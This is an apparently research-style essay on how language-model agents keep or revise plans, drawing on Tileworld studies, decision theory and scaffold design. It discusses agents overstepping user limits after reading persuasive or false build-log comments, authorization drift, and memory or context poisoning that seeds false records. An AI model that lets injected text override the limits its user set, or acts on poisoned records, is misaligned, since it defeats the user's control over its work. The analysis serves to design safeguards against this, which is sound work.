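Open-minded commitment ends when the agent no longer has the goal. This is risky for a language-model agent if its goal is whatever the model favours at the moment, because a shift in preference would then be enough to end the commitment. The risk is smaller if the goal is a record that only the user can change. Codex's goal mode resembles this safer arrangement, since the two statuses the model can set, "complete" and "blocked", match the two conditions that end single-minded commitment.

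### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider its plan is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulation for studying it. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes with tiles. Objects appear and disappear while the agent works, at a rate the researcher chooses.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified Tileworld, where agents fill holes that appear and vanish. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The world kept changing while an agent planned. Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, because they spent their time filling holes instead of reviewing sound plans. When it changed quickly, cautious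 agents could do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could stockpile tiles. The experiment ran each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change 51 times, for 7,854 runs in total. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds.

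The advantage of commitment grew as the world changed faster, reached a peak and then shrank. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little time. In a faster world, reviewing options takes time the agent needs to act. But in a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of its possible tasks, so missing a good opportunity is a greater loss.

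Commitment never became a disadvantage in Pollack's experiment, perhaps because even the most committed agent used IRMA's filter, whose override could still let important options through. Kinny and Georgeff, by contrast, had used a modified version of filtering. The agents in both experiments always valued points the same way, so the results show that commitment can save time, but not whether it protects an agent whose preferences change.

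### How often to check a plan

A simple model shows why both extremes are costly. Suppose that checking a plan costs *c*, that a sound plan becomes invalid with a small probability *r* at each step, and that every step on an invalid plan wastes one unit. If the agent checks every *k* steps, it pays *c*/*k* per step for checking. The plan fails about *rk* times per interval, on average about halfway through, and each failure wastes about *k*/2 steps. Dividing the waste by the *k* steps in the interval gives *rk*/2, so the total is

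cost per step ≈ *c*/*k* + *rk*/2

The cost is lowest when the two parts are equal, at *k* = √(2*c*/*r*). For *c* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.03:

| Steps between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of wasted steps | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.300 | 0.375 |

The formula is approximate and works best when *rk* is well below 1. It overstates the waste for long intervals, because a plan that has already failed can't fail again before the next check. An exact calculation for 20 steps gives a total of about 0.34, if the step on which the plan fails also counts as wasted.

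The model also makes several assumptions about the agent and its task:

- The risk of failure is the same at every step.
- Every check detects an invalid plan, and the agent repairs it at once.
- A wasted step costs the same whenever it happens, so no single step does irreversible damage.
- A check never turns a good plan into a bad one.

A real migration could break all of these assumptions. An agent should check its plan before deleting the old framework, even if it checked recently. A preference shift breaks the last assumption.

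### Planning frequency in language-model agents

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe a similar trade-off for language models. In their framework, an agent should replan only when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

E[*V*(new plan) − *V*(old plan)] > *C*(tokens) + *C*(delay) + *C*(instability)

*V* is the reward the agent can expect from continuing with a plan. Instability is the harm from changing course too often, and it gets worse when the new plans are poor. The researchers use the formula to explain what they hope an agent will learn in training, and the agent doesn't calculate any of the quantities in it.

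They tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. The scaffold had the model plan at fixed intervals, with 100 games for each setting:

| When the model planned | Average reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and scored barely better than never planning. In a second task, the agent had to find a route through a network while seeing only the nearby nodes. Agents that planned at every step were the most likely to return to the node they had just left. Frequent replanning seems to have caused these wasteful reversals, though context rot may also have contributed. Agents that never planned also backtracked often, so having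 a plan made agents more consistent.

The best planning interval depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the network when it planned at most about once, perhaps because the task was easy enough to solve without a plan. It did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, but partly because it confused the required plan format with one it had learnt for reasoning.

Paglieri and colleagues tried letting models decide when to plan. Given instructions such as "plan only when necessary", the models tended to plan either always or never. The researchers then trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals, and then practised the game with rewards for success. The trained agent scored 0.387 and wrote only 1,714 tokens per game. A version trained in the same two stages but without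 plans scored 0.298. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage, the agent that could plan scored 0.210, lower than the 0.274 of an agent that never planned.

Even the best agent often changed plans without a clear reason. According to a judge model, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for good reasons, such as a monster arriving. The remaining 39% may include plans that took longer than 15 steps. Newer models may be better at following an instruction to replan only when necessary, but these results suggest that developers should test this before relying on it.

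### Keeping or revising a subgoal on evidence

An agent can also reconsider its plan when something goes wrong instead of at fixed intervals. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a design in which a planner gives an actor one subgoal at a time to carry out. If the actor sees a problem, it can return control to the planner without acting and describe its evidence. The planner's instructions are to revise the subgoal "if a necessary premise fails" and otherwise to keep it.

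The two models may disagree about the facts, so before they discuss a subgoal, each reports what it sees in a fixed format, such as the number of locked doors and what is directly ahead. A program compares the reports and shows both models any differences. Neither report counts as correct by default. While the game is paused, the models have up to three rounds to look again and revise their reports, the subgoal or the next action.

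This raised the success rate on MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles with keys and doors, from 38.6% to 54.4% with GPT-5.6-sol as planner and GPT-5.6-terra as actor. The ordinary planner and actor could already replan when the actor reported difficulty, so the gain probably comes from comparing and discussing the facts. On desktop tasks, the success rate was only 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points higher than with the better of two simpler designs.

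Involving the planner made a large difference. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the same two models resolved 98.0% of their disagreements with the full method, but 37.7% when only the actor could reconsider. They resolved 90.8% when the program didn't point out the specific differences. Even when the models agree, they may both be making the same mistake.

An actor also has to notice when a premise of the plan has failed. Li and colleagues gave actors possible or blocked subgoals in 300 Sokoban positions. When the subgoal was blocked, GPT-5.6-sol returned control to the planner in only 0.4% of its responses. The rate rose to 94.5% when the researchers added relevant facts about the position, written by Claude Opus 5. Irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. The small Qwen3-VL-8B improved only from 5.0% to 29.2%, so some models continue with a blocked subgoal even when they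 have the relevant facts.

These failures may be less common in coding agents. In the main experiments, the models worked from screenshots with their extended reasoning switched off. When two copies of GPT-5.6-sol received the position as text instead, they disagreed at 2.5% of handovers, down from 41.6%.

### How a review can let in a preference shift

A review is useful only if the agent can respond to new evidence, but this also makes it susceptible to other influences. For example, if the scaffold prompts the migration agent for its next step just after the agent has read the colleague's comment, the model may choose the patch.

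The checking model can include this risk. Suppose that each check has a probability *q* of leading the agent to abandon a good plan, and that putting this right costs *D*. A check then costs *c* + *qD* instead of *c*, and the best interval becomes

*k* = √(2(*c* + *qD*)/*r*)

With *c* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.03 as before, setting *q* = 5% and *D* = 90 raises the cost of a check from 1.5 to 6. The best interval between checks doubles from 10 steps to 20, and the cost per step at that interval doubles from 0.30 to 0.60. Checking less often offsets only part of the increase, because the agent then spends longer on plans that have failed. Making each check less open to influence reduces *q* directly.

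A scaffold can do this by asking a narrower question. It can store the premises of each step with the plan, for example that the test file exists, that the new framework can run it and that the user still wants the public interface unchanged. It reopens the plan only if one of them fails. The two kinds of review would probably work out as follows in the invoice library:

| Event | "What should you do next?" | "Has a premise of the plan failed?" |
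|---|---|---|
| Somebody has deleted a test file | The agent probably changes its plan | The agent changes its plan |
| The colleague asks for an argument on `export_invoice` | The agent may add it | The agent keeps its plan |
| A tool appears that can convert all the files at once | The agent may switch to it | The agent keeps the slower method |
| A comment falsely claims that the user has lifted the limit | The agent may add the argument | It depends on where the agent checks |

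The third event shows that a narrow trigger can make an agent miss an opportunity. Such misses also made commitment less valuable in a fast-changing Tileworld. A relativized commitment can reduce them. The user could specify in advance that the agent may reconsider its method if another would save at least an hour and leave the interface unchanged. The new tool would meet this condition, but the colleague's patch would not.

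The false claim in the last row is harder to deal with because it concerns a premise, as did the legal department's supposed ban in the experiments by Saebo and colleagues. An agent that checks the premise by rereading the log will find support for the claim, but a program that checks the goal record will show that the user hasn't changed anything. A model can still judge premises that no program can test, but the scaffold should specify which sources count as evidence.

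Some scaffolds revisit the plan only after an action fails. In Liu, Yuan and colleagues' *M-Plan* (2026), a model writes a list of milestones at the start of a task, and a second model gives the agent a hint only when it tries an invalid action or gets stuck. With Qwen3-32B, the system completed 99.3% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 94.3% for HiPlan, which gives hints at every step. M-Plan also differs from HiPlan in its memory of earlier tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to the timing of hints alone.

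This kind of trigger takes little compute and rarely interrupts a sound plan, but it depends on mistakes showing up in the environment. The three failing export tests would set it off just after the colleague's comment entered the context, when the agent is most likely to favour the patch. If the agent then added the argument, the tests would pass and the trigger would not fire, but a premise about the public interface would no longer hold.

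## Resolute choice and commitment devices

An agent that replans only under narrow conditions has fewer occasions to drop a good plan, but some always remain. Economists and philosophers have studied a similar problem in people who make a plan and later prefer something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for a series of choices that each seem to serve a person's concerns well but do not serve them well as a whole.

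### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period. On date τ, the person values a plan at

∫ λ(*t* − τ) · *u*(*t*) d*t*

where *u*(*t*) is the satisfaction from consumption on date *t*, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. As τ moves forward the weights shift, so the best plan can change even if nothing unexpected happens.

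Suppose a person gives satisfaction full weight today, 60% weight if it is a year away and 50% if it is two years away. The person can have 10 units in one year or 15 in two. Today these are worth 6 and 7.5, so the person plans to wait for the 15. A year later the same options are worth 10 and 9, so the person takes the 10. Strotz showed that a person is sure to keep to a plan when reviewing it later only if the weights follow λ(*t*) = *k*ᵗ, so each further year of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. With weights of 100%, 60% and 36%, the person would choose the 10 units both times.

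People whose weights don't follow this pattern may not notice the problem, and keep replacing one plan with another. Strotz called them spendthrifts. Their behavior is now called naive choice, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines as following the best available plan without considering whether one would later depart from it. People who foresee the change can choose the best plan among those they would actually carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning, and it is now better known as sophisticated choice.

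The economist Peter Hammond illustrated the difference in 1976 with a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but who won't want to stop after trying it. A naive chooser tries the drug and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated chooser abstains.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even when they would choose differently without it. The potential addict would try the drug once and stop.

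Strotz also described precommitment, in which people remove their later options or attach a penalty to them. He did this himself by having his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). For Elster, people bind themselves when they act now to make it more likely that they will carry out another decision later.

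*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most people with inconsistent preferences were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute. Very few were sophisticated.

### Patch or migrate?

Suppose the programmer with the invoice library would also accept a smaller job, a patch that keeps the old testing framework working for a while. The agent can patch now, or it can start the migration and decide again at the midpoint. All the values below come from the programmer's original goal:

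```
START
  patch now ............................ 4
  start the migration (costs 2)
    MIDPOINT
      finish (pays 10) ................. 10 − 2 = 8
      abandon it and patch (pays 4) ....  4 − 2 = 2
```

At the midpoint, the agent has read several comments in the build log that praise the patch, and it now prefers to abandon the migration. The comments don't change the values in the tree.

| Chooser | What happens | Value |
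|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts the migration because finishing is worth 8, then abandons it | 2 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would abandon the migration, so it patches now | 4 |
| Buyer of a binding device | Pays 1 to make abandoning impossible, then finishes | 7 |
| Resolute | Starts and finishes without a device | 8 |

The naive chooser does worst, although it aimed for the best outcome. The sophisticated chooser avoids wasted work but gives up half of what the migration could have achieved. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) objects to the standard theory of rational choice on these grounds, arguing that people have to settle for second best if they may treat a rule only as a rough guide and never as a constraint.

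Resolute choice differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue because of what they have already spent. The 2 already spent is gone whatever the agent does at the midpoint. From there, finishing is worth 10 and patching is worth 4, so the original goal favours finishing regardless of what was spent earlier.

Sophisticated choice is hard for a language-model agent because the agent has to predict its own later preferences. Strotz's consumer can calculate next year's weights, since they depend only on the passage of time. The agent's preferences depend on what it reads, and at the start it doesn't know which comments are in the build log. A developer who has watched the agent attempt similar tasks may predict its behaviour better than the agent can.

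### How reliable a reread plan has to be

No agent is perfectly resolute. Let *h* be the chance that a plan the agent rereads will hold until the migration is finished. Relying on it is worth

8*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 6*h*

Relying on the plan is better than patching now, which is worth 4, if *h* is above 1/3, and better than using the binding device, which is worth 7, only if *h* is above 5/6. If a device reduces the payoff by *p* instead of 1, it is better than relying on the plan when *p* is less than 6(1 − *h*), and better than patching now when *p* is less than 4.

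Small risks at each temptation add up over a long deployment. If the agent meets 20 comments that favour the patch and resists each one independently with probability 0.98, then *h* = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. Relying on the plan is then worth about 6, which is better than patching but worse than using the device. With only nine such comments, the plan would barely beat the device. For the plan to beat it with 20, the agent would have to resist each one with a probability of about 0.991.

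The calculation changes if the temptations aren't independent. In the first three rows of this table, the agent would resist 98% of comments on average if it faced all 20 of them in every run:

| Pattern of resistance over 20 temptations | *h* | Value of relying on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Every comment is an independent risk of 2% | 0.67 | 6.0 |
| In 90% of runs the agent resists each comment with probability 99.8%, in the rest with probability 81.8% | 0.87 | 7.2 |
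| In 98% of runs the agent resists every comment, in the rest none | 0.98 | 7.9 |
| The chance of resisting starts at 98% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each comment | 0.55 | 5.3 |

Clustering raises *h* because a run can fail only once. If the agent's weak moments fall in the same few runs, the other runs are safer than the average suggests. *h* is lower if the agent becomes less likely to resist as the run goes on. In general, *h* is the product of the chances of resisting each comment, given that the agent has resisted all the earlier ones. A test with a single comment in a short context measures only the first of these chances.

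Both patterns are plausible. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* found that a task that led to a violation once usually did so again, which suggests that failures cluster by task. The stock-market experiments suggest that earlier drift in the transcript makes further drift more likely, so an agent that has made small concessions may become easier to persuade. A transcript of refusals might have the opposite effect, because the model would have refusals to imitate. Running the whole task many times is a safer way to estimate *h* than multiplying results from short tests.

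Clustering is also less reassuring to a user with one particular task than to a company that averages over thousands of tasks. The average *h* is the wrong number to use for a task on which the agent nearly always gives in.

### How scaffolds bind agents

The colleague's request for a new argument on `export_invoice` can show how a scaffold's features correspond to these strategies. The programmer has forbidden this change, but not the patch in the tree.

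| Arrangement | Closest strategy | What happens if the agent favours the new argument |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold lets the agent edit only test files | Precommitment that removes an option | The agent can't add it |
| A program rejects completion while the public functions differ from the original | Precommitment that makes an option costly | The agent can add it, but has to remove it before it can finish |
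| A second model decides whether the work is complete | Precommitment that depends on another judge | The agent has to get the change past the evaluator |
| The user assigns only tasks that the agent has reliably finished before | Sophisticated choice | The agent is less likely to face the situation |
| The scaffold copies an advisory plan back into the context | Resolute choice, if the model gives the plan weight of its own | The agent can depart from the plan at no cost |
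| The model writes a new plan from its current context at every step | Naive choice | The new plan may include the argument |

The first three arrangements work regardless of what the model would choose at the time, although an evaluator that reads the transcript may be persuaded by the same things as the agent. Codex's goal mode constrains the agent less because the model can declare the objective achieved, though it can't reword it.

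An advisory plan neither removes options nor penalises them, so it can make a difference only through the model's response to it. The plan might restore a fact the model had lost, or draw the model's attention back to the goal and so change which option it favours. The model's behaviour resembles resolute choice only if it gives weight to the plan *because it adopted that plan*. A developer could test for this by giving two groups of agents the same steps in the same place in the context, described to one group as the plan the agent had adopted and to the other as a proposal nobody had accepted. If both groups finish equally often, the agents are responding to the content of the steps and not to the commitment.

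*McClennen on Resolute Choice* argues that McClennen's idea of commitment presupposes two simpler abilities, memory and evaluation, because a person carrying out an earlier commitment has to remember it and apply consistent standards to it. Saving the plan in a file can supply the memory, but it can't ensure that the model evaluates the plan at file 23 by the standards it used at file 1.

### The price of being bound

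Commitment devices look attractive in the tree because the agent knows at the start that finishing will yield 10. Strotz thought that people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain what they will want and which opportunities they will have. For the same reason, they also pay to keep options open.

Suppose there is a chance *v* that the migration turns out to be worthless at the midpoint, for example because the company drops the new framework. A bound agent still has to finish it. The agent has then paid 2 for starting and 1 for the device and gained nothing, for a total of −3. The device is therefore worth

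7(1 − *v*) − 3*v* = 7 − 10*v*

An agent without a device can switch to the patch and still get 2. If its plan would otherwise hold with probability 2/3, relying on the plan is worth 6 − 4*v*. The device is better only if *v* is below 1/6, so a rigid device is a poor choice for a task that has a fair chance of becoming pointless.

A release clause reduces this drawback if the agent can't invoke it just by changing its mind. Ulysses' crew could untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens, but had orders to tighten the ropes if he begged for release before then. In a scaffold, a program that checks the user's goal record can control the release as the crew did.

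### Who binds whom?

Ulysses orders his crew to tie him up, so he is bound by his own decision. With language-model agents, the user usually writes the goal and chooses the restrictions, and the agent works under them. This is closer to a company that requires two signatures on large payments than to a person who locks away their own cigarettes. Elster stressed a similar distinction in politics in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he doubted his earlier view of constitutions as acts of self-binding because the people who write them often want to bind others.

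The difference makes the practical problem easier, because an agent doesn't need to foresee its own change of preference if the user does. People who bind themselves must foresee the change and act in time, which very few did in the experiment on naive and resolute choosers.

It also helps to answer a question that Strotz found almost intractable. If a man sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it, which of his wishes should count? Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own favourites. He saw no neutral way to decide which brother is right. In the invoice library there is one, because the goal belongs to the programmer. The agent's preference at file 23 doesn't give the agent any right to decide what happens to the interface.

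Strotz's problem arises again when the model writes the plan itself, because an early model call then constrains a later one that may know more. Strotz tentatively suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as the dates concerned are not close. By analogy, a plan written before the agent opened the build log is free of the colleague's influence, but like a ReWOO plan it can't allow for what the agent discovers later. There is a good case for making the user's limits binding and letting the model revise its own choice of method.

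### Can an earlier decision justify an act now?

Many philosophers think that resolute choice is irrational. If a person has considered everything they care about and now prefers to abandon a plan, nothing seems left to justify continuing. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe the resulting puzzle, in which the act that appears rational given a person's beliefs and desires can appear irrational given their resolution. They consider this a threat to resolutions in general, because temptation often changes what people judge to be best as well as what they want.

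The philosopher David Gauthier has replied on behalf of resolute choosers that following the plan leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted one. The agent gets 8 if it finishes the migration, whereas it would have got 4 without the plan. Gustafsson answers that this comparison is no longer relevant by the midpoint, because the agent can then only finish or abandon the migration, and it prefers to abandon it.

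Gustafsson then considers other ways to make sense of resolute choice. One is that adopting a plan changes a person's preferences, so that they come to want to carry it out. In that case, he argues, the original preferences were at fault, and the chooser has solved the problem by replacing them. Another is that adopting a plan makes it impossible to do anything else. But people can usually still depart from their plans, and if they can make departure impossible, they have an extra option that belongs at the start of the tree, like the device that costs 1.

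Or perhaps people care about keeping to their plans for its own sake. They then compare "finish, as planned" with "abandon, contrary to the plan", and may prefer to finish. Gustafsson doubts that it is reasonable to care about this once the original reasons for the plan no longer apply. In his view, calling the wish to be steadfast a second-order preference doesn't help, since the wish already belongs among the things the person cares about.

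On a more modest version, people should keep to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. This never requires them to act against their preferences, but it doesn't help an agent at the midpoint, which prefers to depart.

These objections count against resolute choice as a theory of what is rational for the chooser, but they matter less to someone designing an agent for a user. The programmer judges the migration by the original goal, and finishing is better by that standard whatever the agent prefers halfway through. Even if resoluteness amounts to changing one's preferences, as one objection holds, a developer would be happy with an agent that came to prefer finishing because it had a plan. Such an agent is hard to build in practice, because an agent that acts only on its current preferences will ignore any plan that doesn't change them.

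### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, devised a case that separates the benefits of intending an act from the benefits of doing it. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money is in the person's bank account by ten in the morning, before the time to drink. The person is then free to change their mind.

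Drinking can't affect the payment, so by the afternoon the person has a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Anyone who realizes this at midnight will find it hard to form the intention. The contract also forbids commitment devices, such as hiring a hypnotist or signing away one's fortune if one doesn't drink. A resolute chooser could earn the money by forming the intention and then drinking the toxin.

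Kavka concludes that people can't simply order themselves to intend something, because intentions depend on reasons for the intended act, much as beliefs depend on evidence. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) argues that arguably the most popular approach to the puzzle fails. On that approach, whether someone can intend to drink the toxin depends on whether drinking it would be rational.

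If Kavka is right, a written plan isn't an intention in his sense. A model can write "drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon" in a file as easily as any other sentence. A scanner that read only the file would pay out every time, so the file would be poor evidence of what the agent would do. A user who relies on an agent's statement that it will leave the interface alone has the same problem.

The migration is an easier case for resolute choice than the toxin. Drinking the toxin achieves nothing once the money has arrived, but finishing the migration still produces most of the value the programmer wanted. Someone can therefore reject resolute choice in Kavka's story and still want an agent to finish the migration.

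### Refusing to reopen the question

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton defends resolutions without claiming that people should act against their considered preferences. He defines a resolution as an intention that people form partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. He defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily because of those desires.

Holton's defence has to answer Bratman's objection that people can't create a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. For example, a young smoker should give up soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. Smoking this morning seems unreasonable if she has resolved to stop today, but reasonable if she has resolved to stop next week. The resolution alone appears to make the difference, as though she had created a reason just by making it.

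Holton replies that a resolution gives her a reason not to *reconsider*, at least when the desires it was meant to defeat prompt her to. Once she reconsiders, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may even judge it better to smoke. He compares this to living under a perverse god who punishes every correct long division. It would be irrational for people to train themselves to get the answers wrong, but not to avoid doing long division. The justification is practical, because people who don't reopen such questions tend to do better at achieving their long-term goals.

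In the toxin case, this implies that someone who reconsiders after receiving the money should decide not to drink. It is less clear whether they should reconsider, because the intention has already served its purpose, but the wish to avoid the illness is the kind of desire the resolution was meant to withstand. Holton adds that if people got most of life's necessities by forming intentions like the one to drink the toxin, parents would sensibly raise children who never reconsidered.

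In a later version of Holton's account, a resolution is a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let temptation change the first. Liberman questions in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) whether such a resolution would block reconsideration, arguing that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as it could undermine the first alone. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues similarly that temptation can undermine any additional intention or desire to be resolute, because it makes the reasons for giving in especially vivid.

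This objection is stronger for language-model agents than for people. If a developer adds the instruction "do not reconsider the plan because of comments in the build log", it sits in the same context as the comments, and the same model weighs both. Holton also thinks that the refusal to reconsider must be an unreflective habit, because someone who is deciding whether to reconsider has already begun reconsidering. In the ordinary agent loop, the model must produce the next action on every call, and nothing prevents it from reconsidering the whole plan each time.

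Training might give a model something like the habit of not reconsidering its plans. Otherwise, the scaffold can enforce a plan and let the model reconsider it only under narrow conditions. This protects the plan in the way Holton recommends, but the protection comes from the program, so it is a commitment device, with the usual advantages and drawbacks.

### Money pumps and rejected options

Agents can also waste effort when no temptation has changed their preferences. Gustafsson opens with a professor choosing among three contracts. She prefers the well-paid junior post to the prestigious senior one, an intermediate post to the junior one, and the senior post to the intermediate one. She starts with the senior post, and a dean charges her $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges she has the senior post again and $60 less. Philosophers call such a chooser a money pump, and Gustafsson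 uses cases like this to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

A subtler kind of money pump exploits gaps in an agent's preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg with the dollar, so their preferences have a gap and are therefore incomplete.

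Suppose the person can keep the egg or give it up for a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. They might give up the egg, since they don't prefer it to the album. They might then take the egg minus a dollar, since they don't prefer the album to that either. Each step is permissible, but they end up with the egg they started with and one dollar less.

Thornley's remedy is for the person to remember the options they have turned down and never choose anything they consider worse than one of them. After turning down the egg, they can't take the egg minus a dollar, so they choose the album. Their choice therefore depends on their history, because someone who had never been offered the full egg could take either.

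Thornley proves that this rule never requires agents to act against their preferences, as long as they know which choices are coming, can predict what they would choose later, and have transitive strict preferences (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C). Gustafsson would object that the lost dollar is no longer relevant once the full egg is no longer available. But Thornley is asking what capable artificial agents are likely to do, and an agent has little reason to reject a rule that prevents losses and never conflicts with its preferences.

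A scaffold can give an agent the memory it needs to follow this rule. Suppose the migration agent can't rank two ways of converting the test files, one faster to run and the other easier to read. It chooses the readable way and converts ten files. If it now switches to the fast way, it will have to redo those ten files, which is worse than choosing the fast way at the start. A log entry that records the rejected option would let the agent recognize this, even after compaction.

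Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops the idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from there on, and excludes any that was previously worse than another of them. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never ends up with a plan that is worse than another it could have followed. For naive choosers, but not sophisticated ones, the proof covers uncertain situations only if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For resolute choosers the result follows almost immediately, because they adopt a plan that is not worse than any other and then carry it out.

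An agent can avoid money pumps without having a utility function, meaning a single scale of value on which it ranks every outcome. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. On a single scale, the missing preferences would have to be ties. Mushroom and pepperoni would both equal anchovy, and so equal each other, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni. Thornley's rule protects this person from money pumps without adding the missing preferences.

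Researchers disagree about whether an agent that can't rank some of its options would gradually come to behave as if it could. Petersen argues that following one acceptable plan doesn't make the others unacceptable. A mule that can't rank hay and water may walk towards the hay, and an observer can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Petersen also proves that some gaps in an agent's preferences always remain when it meets options it had never considered. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that the argument only moves the narrowing of preferences to the first step, when the agent picks its plan.

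Neither Thornley's rule nor Petersen's is meant for an agent whose preferences shift. In the tree, the agent turned down an immediate patch to start the migration. At the midpoint, abandoning the migration would give it the same patch after wasted work. That is worse than the patch it turned down, so Thornley's rule forbids abandoning. But the agent now considers finishing worse than abandoning, and so, by transitivity, worse than the immediate patch. The rule therefore forbids finishing too. Thornley's proof excludes this deadlock by assuming that an agent which can predict its later choices, and whose preferences stay the same, would never have started. A log of rejected options would help the migration agent only if it also contained the original ranking, in which finishing comes first, and if something other than the agent's current preferences applied that ranking.

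## Errors, reinterpretation and tampering in stored goals

Making an agent follow a written record helps only if the record is right. An agent that saves a mistake in its notes can repeat it for hours, whereas without notes it might have got the next step right.

### The guard and the tea

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game Pokémon Blue in a scaffold by the independent developer Joel Zhang. The model kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, and smaller ones such as contingency plans. Every 100 turns a summary replaced the list of recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the scaffold had the summaries compressed again. Every 25 turns a second instance of Gemini read the same context and criticized the play.

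In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea instead. Gemini several times concluded that it needed the tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

The report uses the term "context poisoning" for the worst cases, in which false statements had spread through both the goals and the summaries. These errors often took a very long time to undo. In one case, the model planned to walk into a house and out again to try to get a guard to move. The critic didn't reliably help with such fixations and sometimes caused them, perhaps because it read the same false statements as the player.

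In a second run, the prompt told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The instruction prevented several errors of this kind, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

### How an error becomes a fact

The tea came from the model's training, but an ordinary slip can have the same effect:

1. The model draws a wrong conclusion, for example from a test that failed because of a typing error.
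2. It saves the conclusion as a plain statement, without the evidence or any sign of doubt.
3. After compaction or in a new session, it rereads the statement and can't tell how weak the evidence was.
4. It acts on the statement and writes further notes that assume it is true.

The migration agent might write "the new framework cannot create temporary folders" in its scratchpad. The next session could then add "export tests need a new argument" to the plan, and a third session could mark the files as blocked. The three records would seem to support each other, although all come from one typing error. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of this kind of false corroboration. Starting a fresh session wouldn't help, because the agent reads the notes first.

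Whether the errors spread depends on how often the model copies them. Suppose a store holds *n* records, a share *f* of them false, and the model's next record is false with probability *g*. The expected share afterwards is (*nf* + *g*)/(*n* + 1), so it changes by

(*g* − *f*)/(*n* + 1)

The share of false records, *f*, tends to grow when *g*, the chance that the next record is false, is larger than *f*. If 4 of 10 records are false, adding one record raises the expected share to about 42% when *g* is 0.6 and lowers it to about 38% when *g* is 0.2. Each new record changes the share less as the store grows, so early errors have the largest effect.

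Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, seeded stores with false records and let models add records but never delete them. Most stores drifted towards one of two extremes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, false records took over in all 20 runs. In a test with 36 real facts, when every record the models retrieved was false, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. These rates may not apply to real agents, because the models retrieved records at random and the results changed a lot when a search picked the most relevant ones.

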